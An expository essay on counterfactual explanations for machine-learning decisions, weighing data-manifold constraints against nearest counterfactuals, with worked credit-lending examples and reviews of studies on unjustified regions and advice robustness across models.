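# Should Counterfactual Explanations Be Constrained to the Data Manifold?

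## The two kinds of counterfactual and what divides them

A counterfactual explanation explains an automated decision by describing a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this as a way to explain decisions under European data protection law. In the paper's example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 a year and adds that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant learns something definite about the decision without having to understand the system that made it. Three years later, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) tabulated more than fifty technical papers on producing explanations and recommendations of this kind.

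Counterfactual methods differ over which changed inputs are acceptable. Some look for the closest input that changes the decision, whether or not it resembles real data. Many others require that resemblance, since an applicant gains little from hearing about a person who could not exist. Critics object that this restriction brings facts about the population into an explanation of the model, and that it can hide how the model treats unusual cases.

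### Searching for the nearest counterfactual

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x describing a case (an applicant's income, debts, years in work) and returns a label such as "approve" or "refuse". If every case is a point in a space with one axis per feature, the classifier divides that space into regions, and the border between approval and refusal is its decision boundary. A refused applicant sits on the wrong side. The search that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed looks for the shortest way across:

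minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x′ is the changed input, y′ is the desired decision and d measures distance. The original paper imposes the condition through a penalty, minimising λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) and raising λ until the output is close enough to y′. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's decision, and the nearest counterfactual is the closest valid one.

The counterfactual depends a good deal on the choice of d. Wachter and colleagues recommended summing the absolute changes in the features, each divided by a measure of how widely that feature varies in the data. This "Manhattan" distance tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two features, which are easier to explain.

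The data enter the objective only through that scaling. Nothing in the objective requires x′ to describe a plausible person, and some counterfactuals in the 2017 paper do not. In one test, a small neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. With an unscaled distance, the counterfactuals included grade-point averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling the distance fixed this. The problem looked harder for images, because changes too small for a viewer to notice can flip a classifier's decision (an input altered in this way is an adversarial example). The paper commented that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original input.

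### Adding the constraint

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, turned that comment into a formal condition:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and p(x′ | y′) ≥ δ

The new term is the density at x′ of real cases in the desired class, and δ is the lowest density the designer will accept. In other methods, the condition is x′ ∈ M, where M is the data manifold. Either way, the solution is a constrained counterfactual, the closest input that resembles real data and receives a different decision. Researchers call such an input plausible.

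A manifold is a curve or surface, possibly bent, inside a larger space. A curved sheet of paper, for example, is two-dimensional, although it takes three coordinates to locate a point on it in a room. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data have a similar structure. Photographs of one object under changing light and from changing angles may contain a million pixels each, but only a few things vary between them. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) traces such structure to the constraints that physical laws impose. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) gives a simpler example. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so if one is plotted against the other, the points cluster around the line where the two are equal. The same paper notes that the hypothesis fails when features are independent of one another. Authors working with tables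 of personal data use the term loosely, for any region where real cases are dense.

A designer must estimate M by inferring from a finite sample of past cases which other cases could occur. Artelt and Hammer fit a handful of overlapping bell curves to the training data. Others train a generative model to imitate the data and search only among its outputs. *P2CE* (Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) uses an outlier detector, on the ground that a point outside the data may not be reachable for the person concerned. Some methods avoid the inference by returning only members of the dataset, which leaves them few options where data are sparse. A constrained counterfactual therefore depends on an estimate of the population, as well as on the classifier and the distance that determine the nearest counterfactual.

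### An invented applicant

An invented example illustrates both kinds of counterfactual. A lender looks at income and debt, each measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The two follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.99, so nearly everyone lies close to the line debt = income, which stands in for M. The lender computes 2 × income − debt and approves anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant with low income and low debt, at (−1, −1), scores −1 and is refused.

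The shortest straight route to the boundary raises income by 0.4 and cuts debt by 0.2, ending at (−0.6, −1.2), 0.45 away. The change is small, but almost nobody has the resulting profile. Mahalanobis distance shows this because it takes correlations into account, so a step across the line debt = income counts for much more than a step along it. By this measure, the applicant is 1.0 from the population mean and the nearest counterfactual is 4.3 from it. About one random draw in 12,000 lies that far out.

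If the search must stay on the line, debt equals income and the score is the applicant's income. Approval then begins at (0, 0), the profile of an average person, at a distance of 1.41. A density threshold gives answers in between, as the table shows.

| Profile (income, debt) | How it arises | Distance from applicant | Mahalanobis distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, −1.2) | nearest counterfactual | 0.45 | 4.3 |
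| (−0.5, −1) | income changes, debt stays | 0.50 | 3.6 |
| (−0.41, −0.83) | constrained, excluding the most unusual 1 in 90 people | 0.61 | 3 |
| (−0.28, −0.55) | constrained, excluding the most unusual 1 in 7 | 0.85 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | constrained to the line debt = income | 1.41 | 0 |

Each of these profiles scores exactly 0, so the classifier alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. (With the Manhattan distance of the 2017 paper, the nearest counterfactual would be the one that changes income only.)

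Suppose that debt rises with income, because people who earn more take on larger mortgages. The applicant reads the nearest counterfactual as advice, finds work that pays 0.4 more, and takes on 0.4 more debt. The new profile is (−0.6, −0.6), which scores −0.6, so the lender refuses again. In general, if each unit of income brings α units of debt, the applicant must raise income by 1/(2 − α) to be approved. With α = 1, the increase is a full unit and the applicant ends up at (0, 0), the same point that the constrained search returned.

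*Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) makes the same point with income and expenditure. In its example, a lender approves applicants whose income exceeds their expenditure by 1, and an applicant has an income of 1 and an expenditure of 0.5. An analyst who treated the two as separate would recommend earning 0.5 more. But if expenditure rises by α for each extra unit of income, the applicant must earn 0.5/(1 − α) more, and if α is 1 or greater, no rise in income is enough.

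Ignoring such dependence can also make advice too demanding. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000, whose nearest counterfactual is a $25,000 raise. People in the example save 30 per cent of their salary, so a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the balance, and the two changes together would be enough to change the decision.

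The correlation of 0.99 could instead arise because older people have both higher incomes and larger mortgages, while a raise by itself leaves debt unchanged. In that case α is 0 and the applicant needs an income gain of only 0.5. The constrained counterfactual doubles that gain and adds a full standard deviation of debt, which lowers the score. Someone who received only this explanation couldn't learn from it that the lender counts debt against them.

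The constrained counterfactual can even fail to reveal that the lender rewards debt and penalises income. Suppose the lender changes the score to 2 × debt − income. On the line debt = income, this score still equals the applicant's income, so the constrained counterfactual is still (0, 0). The nearest counterfactual moves to (−1.2, −0.6), a profile with less income and more debt than the applicant has. Anyone who saw it would realise that something was wrong with the rule.

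The manifold shows which combinations of income and debt occur, but not what happens to one when a person changes the other. Staying on the manifold is a reasonable substitute for causal knowledge when the correlation reflects cause and effect in the right direction, but it can mislead otherwise. Feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a decision, involves a similar choice about whether to query the model on incomes and debts that rarely occur together.

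### The argument for the constraint

Defenders of the constraint can set out their case as follows.

1. People receive counterfactual explanations in order to understand a decision and do something about it.
2. A profile that nobody has, or that this person cannot arrive at, is of little use for that purpose and may mislead.
3. The search for a nearest counterfactual often ends at such a profile, because its objective makes no reference to which profiles occur.
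4. Profiles in well-populated regions are realistic, and so are more likely to be within reach.

Therefore a method should search only where real data lie.

New methods still build in the constraint. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) motivates it with an example: learning that ten bedrooms would push a Manhattan condo's price above $1 million is not very useful if Manhattan has no ten-bedroom condos. The paper represents realism as a set of rules that hold in the dataset, each forbidding some combination of values, such as a doctorate before the age of 17. An existing program called DiCE proposes counterfactuals, a solver moves each one to a nearby profile that breaks no rule, and the method then checks that the decision still changes.

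On four datasets, between 55.9 and 100 per cent of DiCE's own counterfactuals broke at least one rule. After the repair none did, and on most datasets the counterfactuals moved less than 10 per cent further from the original case. This is good evidence that unconstrained searches often leave the data, at least by this standard of realism. The lack of violations after the repair is less informative, since the method rejects anything that breaks a rule, and the rules can be no better than the sample behind them. In the paper's small worked example, the rules exclude a one-bedroom, one-bathroom condo of 1,750 square feet because the sample contains condos with more bedrooms and less space, such as one with two bedrooms and two bathrooms in 1,400 square feet, yet they allow a one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms.

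Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, give a different reason for favouring dense regions. A lender can usually train several classifiers that are about equally accurate, and these agree where data are plentiful but diverge where data are sparse. A counterfactual in a sparse region may therefore get the desired result from one classifier but not from another that the lender could just as well have deployed. Their method, DensityFlow, steers each counterfactual towards regions where the desired class is dense enough. They acknowledge that under a strict density threshold the person may have to change more, or no acceptable counterfactual may remain.

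The weakest step is probably the inference that a realistic profile is within the applicant's reach. A profile can be common in the population and still be unattainable for a particular applicant, which is why researchers distinguish plausible changes from actionable ones. DensityFlow's rationale does not depend on this inference, but it supports a narrower conclusion about advice that should remain valid across models.

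### The argument against it

The critics begin from a different idea of what the explanation is for.

1. An explanation of a decision should describe the behaviour of the model that made it.
2. The model returns a decision for every possible input, and its responses to rare inputs are part of its behaviour.
3. Where the data lie is a fact about the population, which the designer estimates separately from the model.
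4. A search confined to that estimate can return the same counterfactual for models that behave differently.

Therefore a constrained counterfactual may fail to explain the model, and may conceal something that the model does.

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that methods relying on a generative model leave this second model to learn what is realistic, so the resulting counterfactual may look sensible to a human reader without being faithful, meaning accurate about the classifier's behaviour. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) argues that if a model's counterfactuals are implausible, the developer should improve the model instead of relying on the explanation method to make them plausible.

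Artelt and Hammer, who favour the constraint, may have supplied the clearest support for the critics' fourth premise. If a classifier never errs on cases that actually occur, every input at which the desired class is dense already receives the desired label, so the requirement f(x′) = y′ is redundant. The constrained counterfactual is then the closest input in a dense region of the desired class, which can be found without using the classifier. Two such classifiers could therefore have identical constrained counterfactuals even if they disagreed about every input outside the data.

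Real classifiers make mistakes, so Artelt and Hammer also proved a local version. It requires only that the model correctly label both this applicant and the closest point of the other class where the data are dense enough. They welcome the result because it shows when a programmer can drop the classifier from the computation and solve an easier problem. A critic will reply that an explanation that can be computed without consulting the model reveals little about that model.

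A defender can answer that if two models give the same decisions for everybody who is likely to apply, it is hard to see whom the shared explanation harms. The strength of this answer depends on how many unlikely applicants there are. In the invented example, a lender with a million applicants would get about eighty who are at least as unusual as the nearest counterfactual, and the model would also be used to decide their cases. The finding that accurate models diverge where data are thin is a reason for someone giving advice to avoid those regions, but an auditor who wants to know how this lender's model differs from equally accurate ones has to look there.

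Most of the disagreement therefore comes from each side's starting premise. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) traces the division to the assumption that features can change independently, which may be appropriate for analysing a classifier but misses the effects of acting in the real world. The 2017 paper listed three aims for an explanation: helping a person understand a decision, contest it, and obtain a better one in future. The argument for the constraint mainly concerns the third aim. A person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing their circumstances is called recourse, and it does depend on how income, debt and savings change together.

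Contesting a decision can require the opposite. Wachter and colleagues defended treating features as independent partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their files for mistakes, and a mistake in one entry need not come with a matching mistake in another. Suppose the lender mistyped our applicant's income, which should be −0.5. The true profile is then (−0.5, −1), which is unusual (about one person in 700 is as far from the mean) but passes the lender's test. If the lender told the applicant that this income would have been enough with debt unchanged, the applicant would know to check the income entry. A search confined to the line debt = income would have excluded that profile.

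## Counterfactuals in regions without training data: the Laugel study

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, examined what happens to counterfactual explanations when a classifier has to label inputs unlike anything in its training data. Their first illustration uses the iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species, reduced to two measurements so that the result can be plotted in two dimensions. They trained two classifiers on 80 per cent of the flowers: a random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees, and a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. Both had an accuracy of 0.78 on the remaining flowers.

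The two maps differ where there are no training flowers. The forest assigned a small square inside one species' region to another species. The support vector machine assigned a corner of the map, far from any training flower, to one species for no evident reason. Accuracy scores are poor at detecting such oddities because the test flowers come from the same parts of the map as the training flowers.

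A search for the nearest counterfactual can end in a region without training data. Laugel and colleagues were concerned with methods that can query a classifier without limit but have no access to its training data. Such a method cannot tell whether a label reflects past cases or is an artefact, their term for a label the classifier assigned without support from such cases. They accept that a classifier has to generalise beyond its training data, but they object to explanations that rest on these artefacts. They consider an explanation that a physician gets from a diagnostic tool "conceptually useless, if not very dangerous" if it has no basis in existing medical cases.

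### Justified and unjustified counterfactuals

Laugel et al. call a counterfactual e justified if a continuous path connects it, without crossing a decision boundary, to a training instance a that has the same label and that the model classifies correctly. Formally, there must be a continuous function h from [0, 1] into the input space with h(0) = a, h(1) = e and f(h(t)) = f(e) for every t.

We can picture the inputs that a lender's model approves as a set of islands. A counterfactual e is justified if its island contains at least one past applicant a whom the model rightly approves, and unjustified otherwise. The path between e and a can bend, as long as it stays on the island. The idea is that the model gives e and a the same label for similar reasons, so someone who trusts its approval of a can also trust its approval of e.

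Nobody can query a black box at every point of a continuous path, so the tests use a chain of points instead. An ε-chain is a finite sequence of points from e to a in which each step is shorter than ε and the model gives every point the same label. As ε shrinks, the chain comes closer to a continuous path. The intermediate points can be any inputs, including profiles that no real person has.

### Searching for unjustified regions

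To find out how common these regions are, Laugel and colleagues devised a procedure called Local Risk Assessment. Unlike the explanation methods under test, it has access to the training data. For a case x, the procedure works as follows.

1. Find a₀, the closest training instance to x that belongs to another class and that the model classifies correctly. Draw a ball around x whose radius is the distance to a₀. Since a₀ is itself a justified counterfactual, a search for a close one has no need to look further out.
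2. Sample a large number of points uniformly from the ball, label them with the model and keep those that receive a₀'s label. These are the candidate counterfactuals.
3. Set ε to the largest distance between any sampled point and its nearest neighbour. Then group the candidates and a₀ with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm. On the setting used here, two points fall in the same cluster exactly when an ε-chain joins them, so every candidate in a₀'s cluster is justified.
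4. Check whether the other clusters connect to data outside the ball. Take a₁, the next closest correctly classified instance with the same label, sample the layer between the distances of a₀ and a₁, and see whether any cluster grows through the new points until it reaches a₁. Repeat with a₂, a₃ and so on.
5. Stop when every original cluster has either joined a training instance or ceased to grow. Those that ceased are unjustified, as are any still growing when the training instances run out.

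The procedure yields two scores. S is 1 if the ball contains any unjustified candidates and 0 otherwise, and R is the share of candidates that are unjustified. Because the sampling is random, the scores are averages over ten runs.

The main experiment used four datasets: iris, artificial points in two interlocking half-moons, Boston house prices, and the news organisation ProPublica's data on criminal reoffending. The team trained a forest of 200 trees on 70 per cent of each dataset and assessed the remaining cases. They also trained a support vector machine on the Boston data to check that the problem was not limited to forests.

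| Dataset and classifier | Cases with an unjustified region nearby (average S) | Unjustified share of candidates (average R) |
|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 41% | 0.05% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 7.0% |
| Boston, random forest | 63% | 16.0% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 29% | 6.1% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 26.6% |

A high percentage in the first column does not imply many regions, because many cases may be exposed to the same one, as Laugel (2020) points out in *Interprétabilité locale post-hoc des modèles de classification "boîtes noires"*, a doctoral thesis that extends the study. The second column measures volume. Because the sampling is uniform, 26.6 per cent is a share of the space around a defendant and does not indicate how many defendants are in that part of the space. The share varies widely from case to case, with a standard deviation of 30.8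 percentage points on the reoffending data.

The procedure may also overstate the problem. In the thesis, the number of sampled points stays fixed as the layers widen, so points in the outer layers lie further apart while ε stays the same. A chain that should reach a training instance could break for lack of points, and the procedure would then count a connected region as unjustified. This is most likely when the data have many features, because the number of points needed to fill a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions.

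### Whether existing methods end up there

A region affects an explanation only if a search returns a point in it. Laugel and colleagues therefore tested three existing generators on the cases where at least a quarter of the candidates were unjustified. Growing Spheres, from the same group, looks for the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance. HCLS looks within a set distance for the input that the classifier most confidently assigns to the other class. LORE fits a small decision tree around the case and tries to change few features; the team modified it to return a point instead of a rule.

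| Dataset and classifier | HCLS | Growing Spheres | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, random forest | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons, random forest | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston, support vector machine | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Boston, random forest | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 94% | 94% | 98% |

These are the shares of counterfactuals that were justified, and the paper highlights the lowest, 63 per cent. That figure deserves little weight because it comes from the iris dataset, where the test set held at most 45 flowers and the reported average of R was 0.05 per cent. A single flower with R at the 25 per cent threshold would have raised that average above 0.5 per cent. If 0.05 is a fraction printed in a percentage column, the reported standard deviation of 0.04 still allows only one or two such flowers.

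On the two real datasets, the generators did better than chance. Picking candidates at random from these balls would have produced an unjustified one at least a quarter of the time. The generators did so at most 16 per cent of the time on the Boston data and 6 per cent on the reoffending data.

The thesis has stronger evidence. Laugel added data on German credit applicants and on the popularity of online news articles, and repeated the test with random forests. If we again count only high-risk cases, 59 per cent of the counterfactuals from Growing Spheres were justified on the credit data, 30 per cent on the news data and 70 per cent on the reoffending data. The earlier paper reported 94 per cent on the reoffending data, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on the set-up.

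Across the five datasets in this test, the methods that stayed closest to the original case did worst. Growing Spheres' counterfactuals were an average distance of 0.90 from the case, and 62 per cent were justified. For LORE, the figures were 1.46 and 91 per cent. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, likewise report that explanations further from the case are less likely to be unjustified. Seeking confident predictions, as HCLS does, was not a reliable safeguard. Fewer than half of its counterfactuals on the news data were justified, so a classifier may be quite confident in a region where it has no supporting cases.

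The choice of classifier also mattered. On the credit data, 93 per cent of cases had an unjustified region nearby under a random forest, compared with 27 per cent under naive Bayes, a simpler method that generally predicted less well. Overfitting is only part of the cause. On the Boston data, Laugel found less risk when the forest's trees were shallow, but a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training instance overfits badly and has no unjustified regions, because every input connects directly to the instance whose label it was given.

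### Connected is not the same as plausible

That last example shows that the criterion can fail at the purpose people have often wanted it to serve. The nearest-instance classifier labels inputs arbitrarily far from its data, and all of them count as justified. The same goes for any classifier with a single straight boundary, such as the invented lender's in the previous section. The straight line between any two approved profiles contains only approved profiles. So if the lender has rightly approved even one past applicant, every valid counterfactual is justified, including the nearest one, which is a profile that almost nobody has.

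Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, treat closeness to the data as a separate requirement, which they call proximity. They motivate it with the example of a credit applicant who is told to earn a negative amount of money. To measure proximity, they take the distance from the counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified training instance of its class, and divide it by the distance from that instance to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one iris flower, the counterfactual from Growing Spheres had a ratio of 0.82, which means it was about as close to the data as the data are to one another. The counterfactual from HCLS had a ratio of 12.98.

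Laugel later found that connectedness does not rule out even adversarial examples. The thesis reports a test of 1,000 adversarial examples on images of handwritten digits, all of which were connected to a correctly classified training image. Laugel concludes that justification is not sufficient for a good counterfactual.

An input can also be typical of the data as a whole and still be unjustified. The forest's stray square on the iris map, for example, lay inside another species' region, so a filter that rejected only outliers could accept a counterfactual there. Artelt and Hammer's density condition is stricter because it requires real cases of the desired class near the counterfactual.

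### An artefact is still a decision

The experiments show that some classifiers have regions with no supporting cases and that some searches end in them. This does not mean that an explanation should leave those regions out. If a lender's model approves profiles in such a region for no good reason, it will still approve any applicant with one of those profiles, so a counterfactual there accurately describes what the model does.

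Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, distinguish explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon that the model is meant to capture. They argue that counterfactuals with little connection to the training data can be valuable as explanations of the model but are typically poor explanations of the phenomenon. They read the connectedness criterion as an attempt to pick out the good explanations of the phenomenon. Laugel makes a similar distinction in the thesis, writing that methods that explain a trained classifier aim to explain its decision, "not the reality it is approximating".

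The physician in the 2019 paper wants to learn about the medical reality. Suppose the tool calls a tumour malignant and reports that a slightly lower reading on one test would have made it benign. If no correctly diagnosed benign case supports that label, the physician has learned nothing about tumours. A justified counterfactual may not help much either, since it guarantees only one supporting patient, who may be at the far end of a long, winding path. The physician might do better to see a₀, the most similar real patient whom the tool correctly placed in the other class. An unjustified counterfactual is still of some use, even to a physician, if it comes with a warning, because it shows that the diagnosis could flip for no medical reason.

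An auditor, by contrast, wants to find the pocket. Real people may already be in it, because an unjustified region by definition contains no correctly classified training instances with its label but can contain misclassified ones. In the reoffending data, a pocket labelled "will reoffend" could contain defendants who did not, and a rule that admitted only justified counterfactuals would keep that pocket out of every explanation. Asher and colleagues raise a related worry about lenders. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same applicant, so a lender can mention the one about income and omit the one that reveals a bias. If the omitted one lay in an unjustified region, the lender could cite the criterion as a respectable reason to withhold it.

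Local Risk Assessment is itself an auditor's tool. To find unjustified regions, it samples the space around a case without regard to where the data lie, and only then uses the training data to decide which of the regions it found lack support.

An unjustified region may not last, which is a problem for someone who wants advice. In one illustration in the thesis, a three-tree forest had an unjustified region near a particular point when its trees could grow to any depth. When Laugel limited the depth to 10, the region merged with one that contained training instances. An applicant who had aimed for such a region would be relying on an accident of how the lender trained the model, and the next version might not have the same region. DensityFlow is designed to avoid thinly populated regions for much the same reason.

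### How later work used the result

Laugel and colleagues concluded that there was no satisfactory way to explain a trained classifier while staying faithful to both the classifier and the data, and that for the time being methods would need access to the training instances. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (2019) adopted the two criteria, proximity and connectedness, as measures of "counterfactual faithfulness". This name can mislead, because proximity compares a counterfactual with the training data, and a counterfactual can score badly on it while accurately describing the classifier's behaviour. *CARE* (2021) made both measures objectives for the search, so criteria that had been used to detect unsupported regions were now used to steer explanations away from them.

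In the thesis, Laugel had also suggested that, given these problems, methods of this kind might be more useful for debugging models, with Local Risk Assessment used to detect unjustified regions. Another suggestion was to train classifiers that do not create such regions.

Some later work also defines connectedness more strictly. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists it as an extension of plausibility and requires the counterfactual to be close to a data point that the model assigns to the same class. A direct line or a series of steps through known data points must link the two, whereas the original definition allowed a chain of any length through any inputs. Under the newer definition, the invented lender's nearest counterfactual would fail unless some approved applicant had a similar profile.

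## Whether constrained advice serves loan applicants better

Acting on a counterfactual explanation usually takes time. Paying down a credit card or building a record of punctual payments takes months, and by then the lender may have retrained or replaced its model. If the new model rejects a profile that the old one would have approved, the applicant has wasted the effort. Tan and colleagues favour dense regions because equally accurate models tend to agree there. If they are right, constrained counterfactuals should remain valid after a model change more often than nearest ones do, and several groups have tested this on credit data.

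### The cost of satisfying two models

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models predict about equally well but disagree about individuals. Two models that each classify 80 per cent of applicants correctly can disagree about as many as 40 per cent of them, if they make their mistakes on different people. The lender has little reason to prefer either model, but its choice determines who gets a loan and what advice rejected applicants receive.

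Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, examined how predictive multiplicity affects advice. They considered a lender that replaces model f with model g after giving advice based on f, and a lender that cannot tell which of several models is best. They treated counterfactuals only as recommendations, not as a way to understand a model. They compared "sparse" methods, which look for the nearest counterfactual, with "data support" methods, which return constrained ones.

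For a fixed model, a constrained counterfactual can never be closer to the applicant than the nearest counterfactual. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions it is at most twice as far away. Their proof starts at the nearest counterfactual and moves to the closest realistic profile. The applicant's own profile is realistic, so this move is no longer than the distance back to the applicant, and the total distance is at most twice that of the nearest counterfactual. However, the proof assumes that the model approves the profile this move reaches. The invented lender in the first section rejects it, and the constrained counterfactual is then more than three times as far away as the nearest one.

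Their main theorem concerns the smallest change that would satisfy both models. Suppose that each model computes a score and refuses anyone who scores zero or less. Averaged over everyone whom at least one model refuses, the cost of satisfying both is at most

α · 8^(1−γ) · [2R_f m_f + 2R_g m_g + π_f a_f + π_g a_g − (1 − π_f) b_f − (1 − π_g) b_g + Δ]^γ

The terms have the following meanings, with those for g defined in the same way as those for f.

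- α and γ convert scores into distances. The theorem assumes that if a person's lower score is t below zero, a move of at most αt^γ will take them to a profile that both models approve. γ lies between 0 and 1.
- π_f is the share of the people refused by f who would in fact have repaid.
- R_f is f's error rate among the people it refuses. Every such error is a wrongful refusal, so R_f equals π_f.
- m_f is the largest amount by which anyone refused by f falls below zero.
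- a_f and b_f are the average scores of refused people who would and would not have repaid. Neither can be positive, so the terms in a lower the bound and the terms in b raise it.
- Δ is the average gap between the two models' scores, |f(x) − g(x)|, over everyone whom at least one of them refuses.

When γ is 1, the terms for f add up to at least the average shortfall of the people f refuses, and the same goes for g. The bound is then α times an allowance for each model's shortfalls, plus α times the models' disagreement, Δ. Pawelczyk and colleagues draw attention to Δ because overall accuracy does not measure it. Two models can make equally many mistakes and still score refused applicants very differently. Advice based on one of them may then understate what the applicant will have to do.

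The theorem's proof assumes that the two models don't give the same person widely different predictions, so the result is least reliable where Δ is large. The bound also has no term for the density of the data, so while it gives a reason to worry about any advice based on a single model, it doesn't imply that constrained advice is safer. The evidence for that comes from experiments.

### Trying the advice on other models

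Pawelczyk and colleagues used two credit datasets. Give Me Some Credit has ten inputs per borrower, and the experiment held two of them fixed, age and number of dependants. HELOC covers American homeowners who applied for credit secured on their homes, and the task is to predict whether they will repay within two years. It has 23 inputs, and 8,291 applicants remained after the team removed incomplete records.

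They generated the nearest counterfactuals with Growing Spheres and with Actionable Recourse, a method for linear models that optimises over a list of permitted changes. They generated the constrained counterfactuals with their own method, which trains a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses each record into a few numbers and rebuilds it. The method then searches among the compressed versions, so each candidate is a record the autoencoder could produce. They then tested each counterfactual on other linear models and random forests whose error rates were within five percentage points of the original model's.

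The constrained counterfactuals remained approved more often than the unconstrained ones in almost every comparison. They did slightly worse on the HELOC data when a linear model replaced the random forest that had generated the advice. They also required larger changes on both datasets, measured by how many percentiles the features had to move.

The paper plots the survival rates but doesn't tabulate them. In the plot for advice generated from a linear model and tested on random forests with the HELOC data, the scale runs only from 0.04 to 0.14. The forests would therefore have refused most of the people who followed the advice, whichever method produced it.

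In an appendix, Pawelczyk and colleagues list the advice for one refused 36-year-old borrower in the Give Me Some Credit data. The table gives some of the entries.

| | Borrower | Growing Spheres | Actionable Recourse | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Times 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Times 90 or more days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Monthly income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |
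| Property loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Only the constrained column makes sense as advice. Growing Spheres produces a negative number of loans, and Actionable Recourse suggests that the borrower fall 60 to 89 days behind on payments twice. But a search for the smallest change would add late payments only if they improved the model's prediction, so the absurd advice probably reveals a fault in the model that the constrained advice hides. Pawelczyk and colleagues comment that people may struggle to distinguish the causes of a classifier's prediction from the causes of real-world outcomes.

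The constrained advice also requires the most from the borrower. It depends on erasing seven late payments, which the experiment classed as changeable. But those payments have already happened, so a borrower can only pay on time from now on and wait for the old entries to lose their effect.

### Stability without the manifold

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, repeated the test with neural networks and much smaller changes. They trained a network on each of six datasets and computed counterfactuals. Then they trained 100 more networks with one record missing from the data, and another 100 from different random starting weights. The table shows how often the networks with new starting weights reversed the promised outcome on the three credit datasets, with the counterfactuals' average distance from the original case in brackets.

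| Method | German credit | HELOC | Taiwanese credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest, by summed changes | 56% (1.33) | 43% (0.24) | 78% (1.56) |
| Nearest, by a search in widening balls | 61% (1.02) | 11% (0.32) | 24% (0.75) |
| Search with a pull towards the data | 40% (5.37) | 34% (0.45) | 53% (2.82) |
| Search through a generative model | 35% (7.15) | 15% (1.35) | 20% (4.24) |
| Widening balls, then Stable Neighbor Search | 12% (3.03) | 0% (1.79) | 11% (2.78) |

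Pawelczyk and colleagues' method, which searches through a generative model, again did better than most of the alternatives. But a search in widening balls, which doesn't use the data's distribution, roughly matched it on two of the three datasets, with counterfactuals less than a quarter as far from the original inputs. A method that pulled counterfactuals more gently towards the data left a third to a half of the advice invalid.

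Black and colleagues' Stable Neighbor Search did best. It starts from an existing counterfactual and searches nearby for a point that the network classifies as approved with high confidence and around which the network's output changes slowly. It doesn't need an estimate of where the data lie. Its counterfactuals were also closer to the applicant than the generative model's on the German and Taiwanese data, but farther away on HELOC.

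Black and colleagues also explain why moving further past a decision boundary does not guarantee a safer counterfactual. A linear model has only one boundary, so 'further' is always safer. A neural network has many, so moving away from one may bring the point closer to another. Across the six datasets, distance explained at most 17 per cent of the variation in how often networks reversed the outcome. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for models built from decision trees. It finds that counterfactuals on the manifold are more robust than the closest ones, but that being on the manifold may not be enough.

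Constrained advice probably survives a change of model largely because it tends to place applicants well inside the approved region. A lender can aim for that directly, without the constraint. The networks in this test were also nearly identical to the original. A lender that adopts a new kind of model or new data makes a bigger change, as the HELOC result for random forests suggests.

### Whether there is a nearby counterfactual at all

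The choice between equally accurate models can also determine whether a search finds any counterfactual close to a person. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) studied this with images and text. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the output of each of several pretrained encoders, which are networks that turn an image or passage into a list of numbers. For each test case, they searched by moving these numbers towards the runner-up class, within a fixed radius and number of steps, and recorded how often the label changed.

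On each of five datasets, the two encoders with the closest accuracy differed by at most two percentage points in accuracy but by much more in how often the search succeeded. The gap in success rate was 65 points on handwritten digits, where accuracy differed by one point, 53 on synthetic shapes, 27 on chest X-rays, 19 on film reviews and 15 on film posters paired with plot summaries. These comparisons may exaggerate the effect, since the same radius can be a large distance in one encoder's space and a small one in another's.

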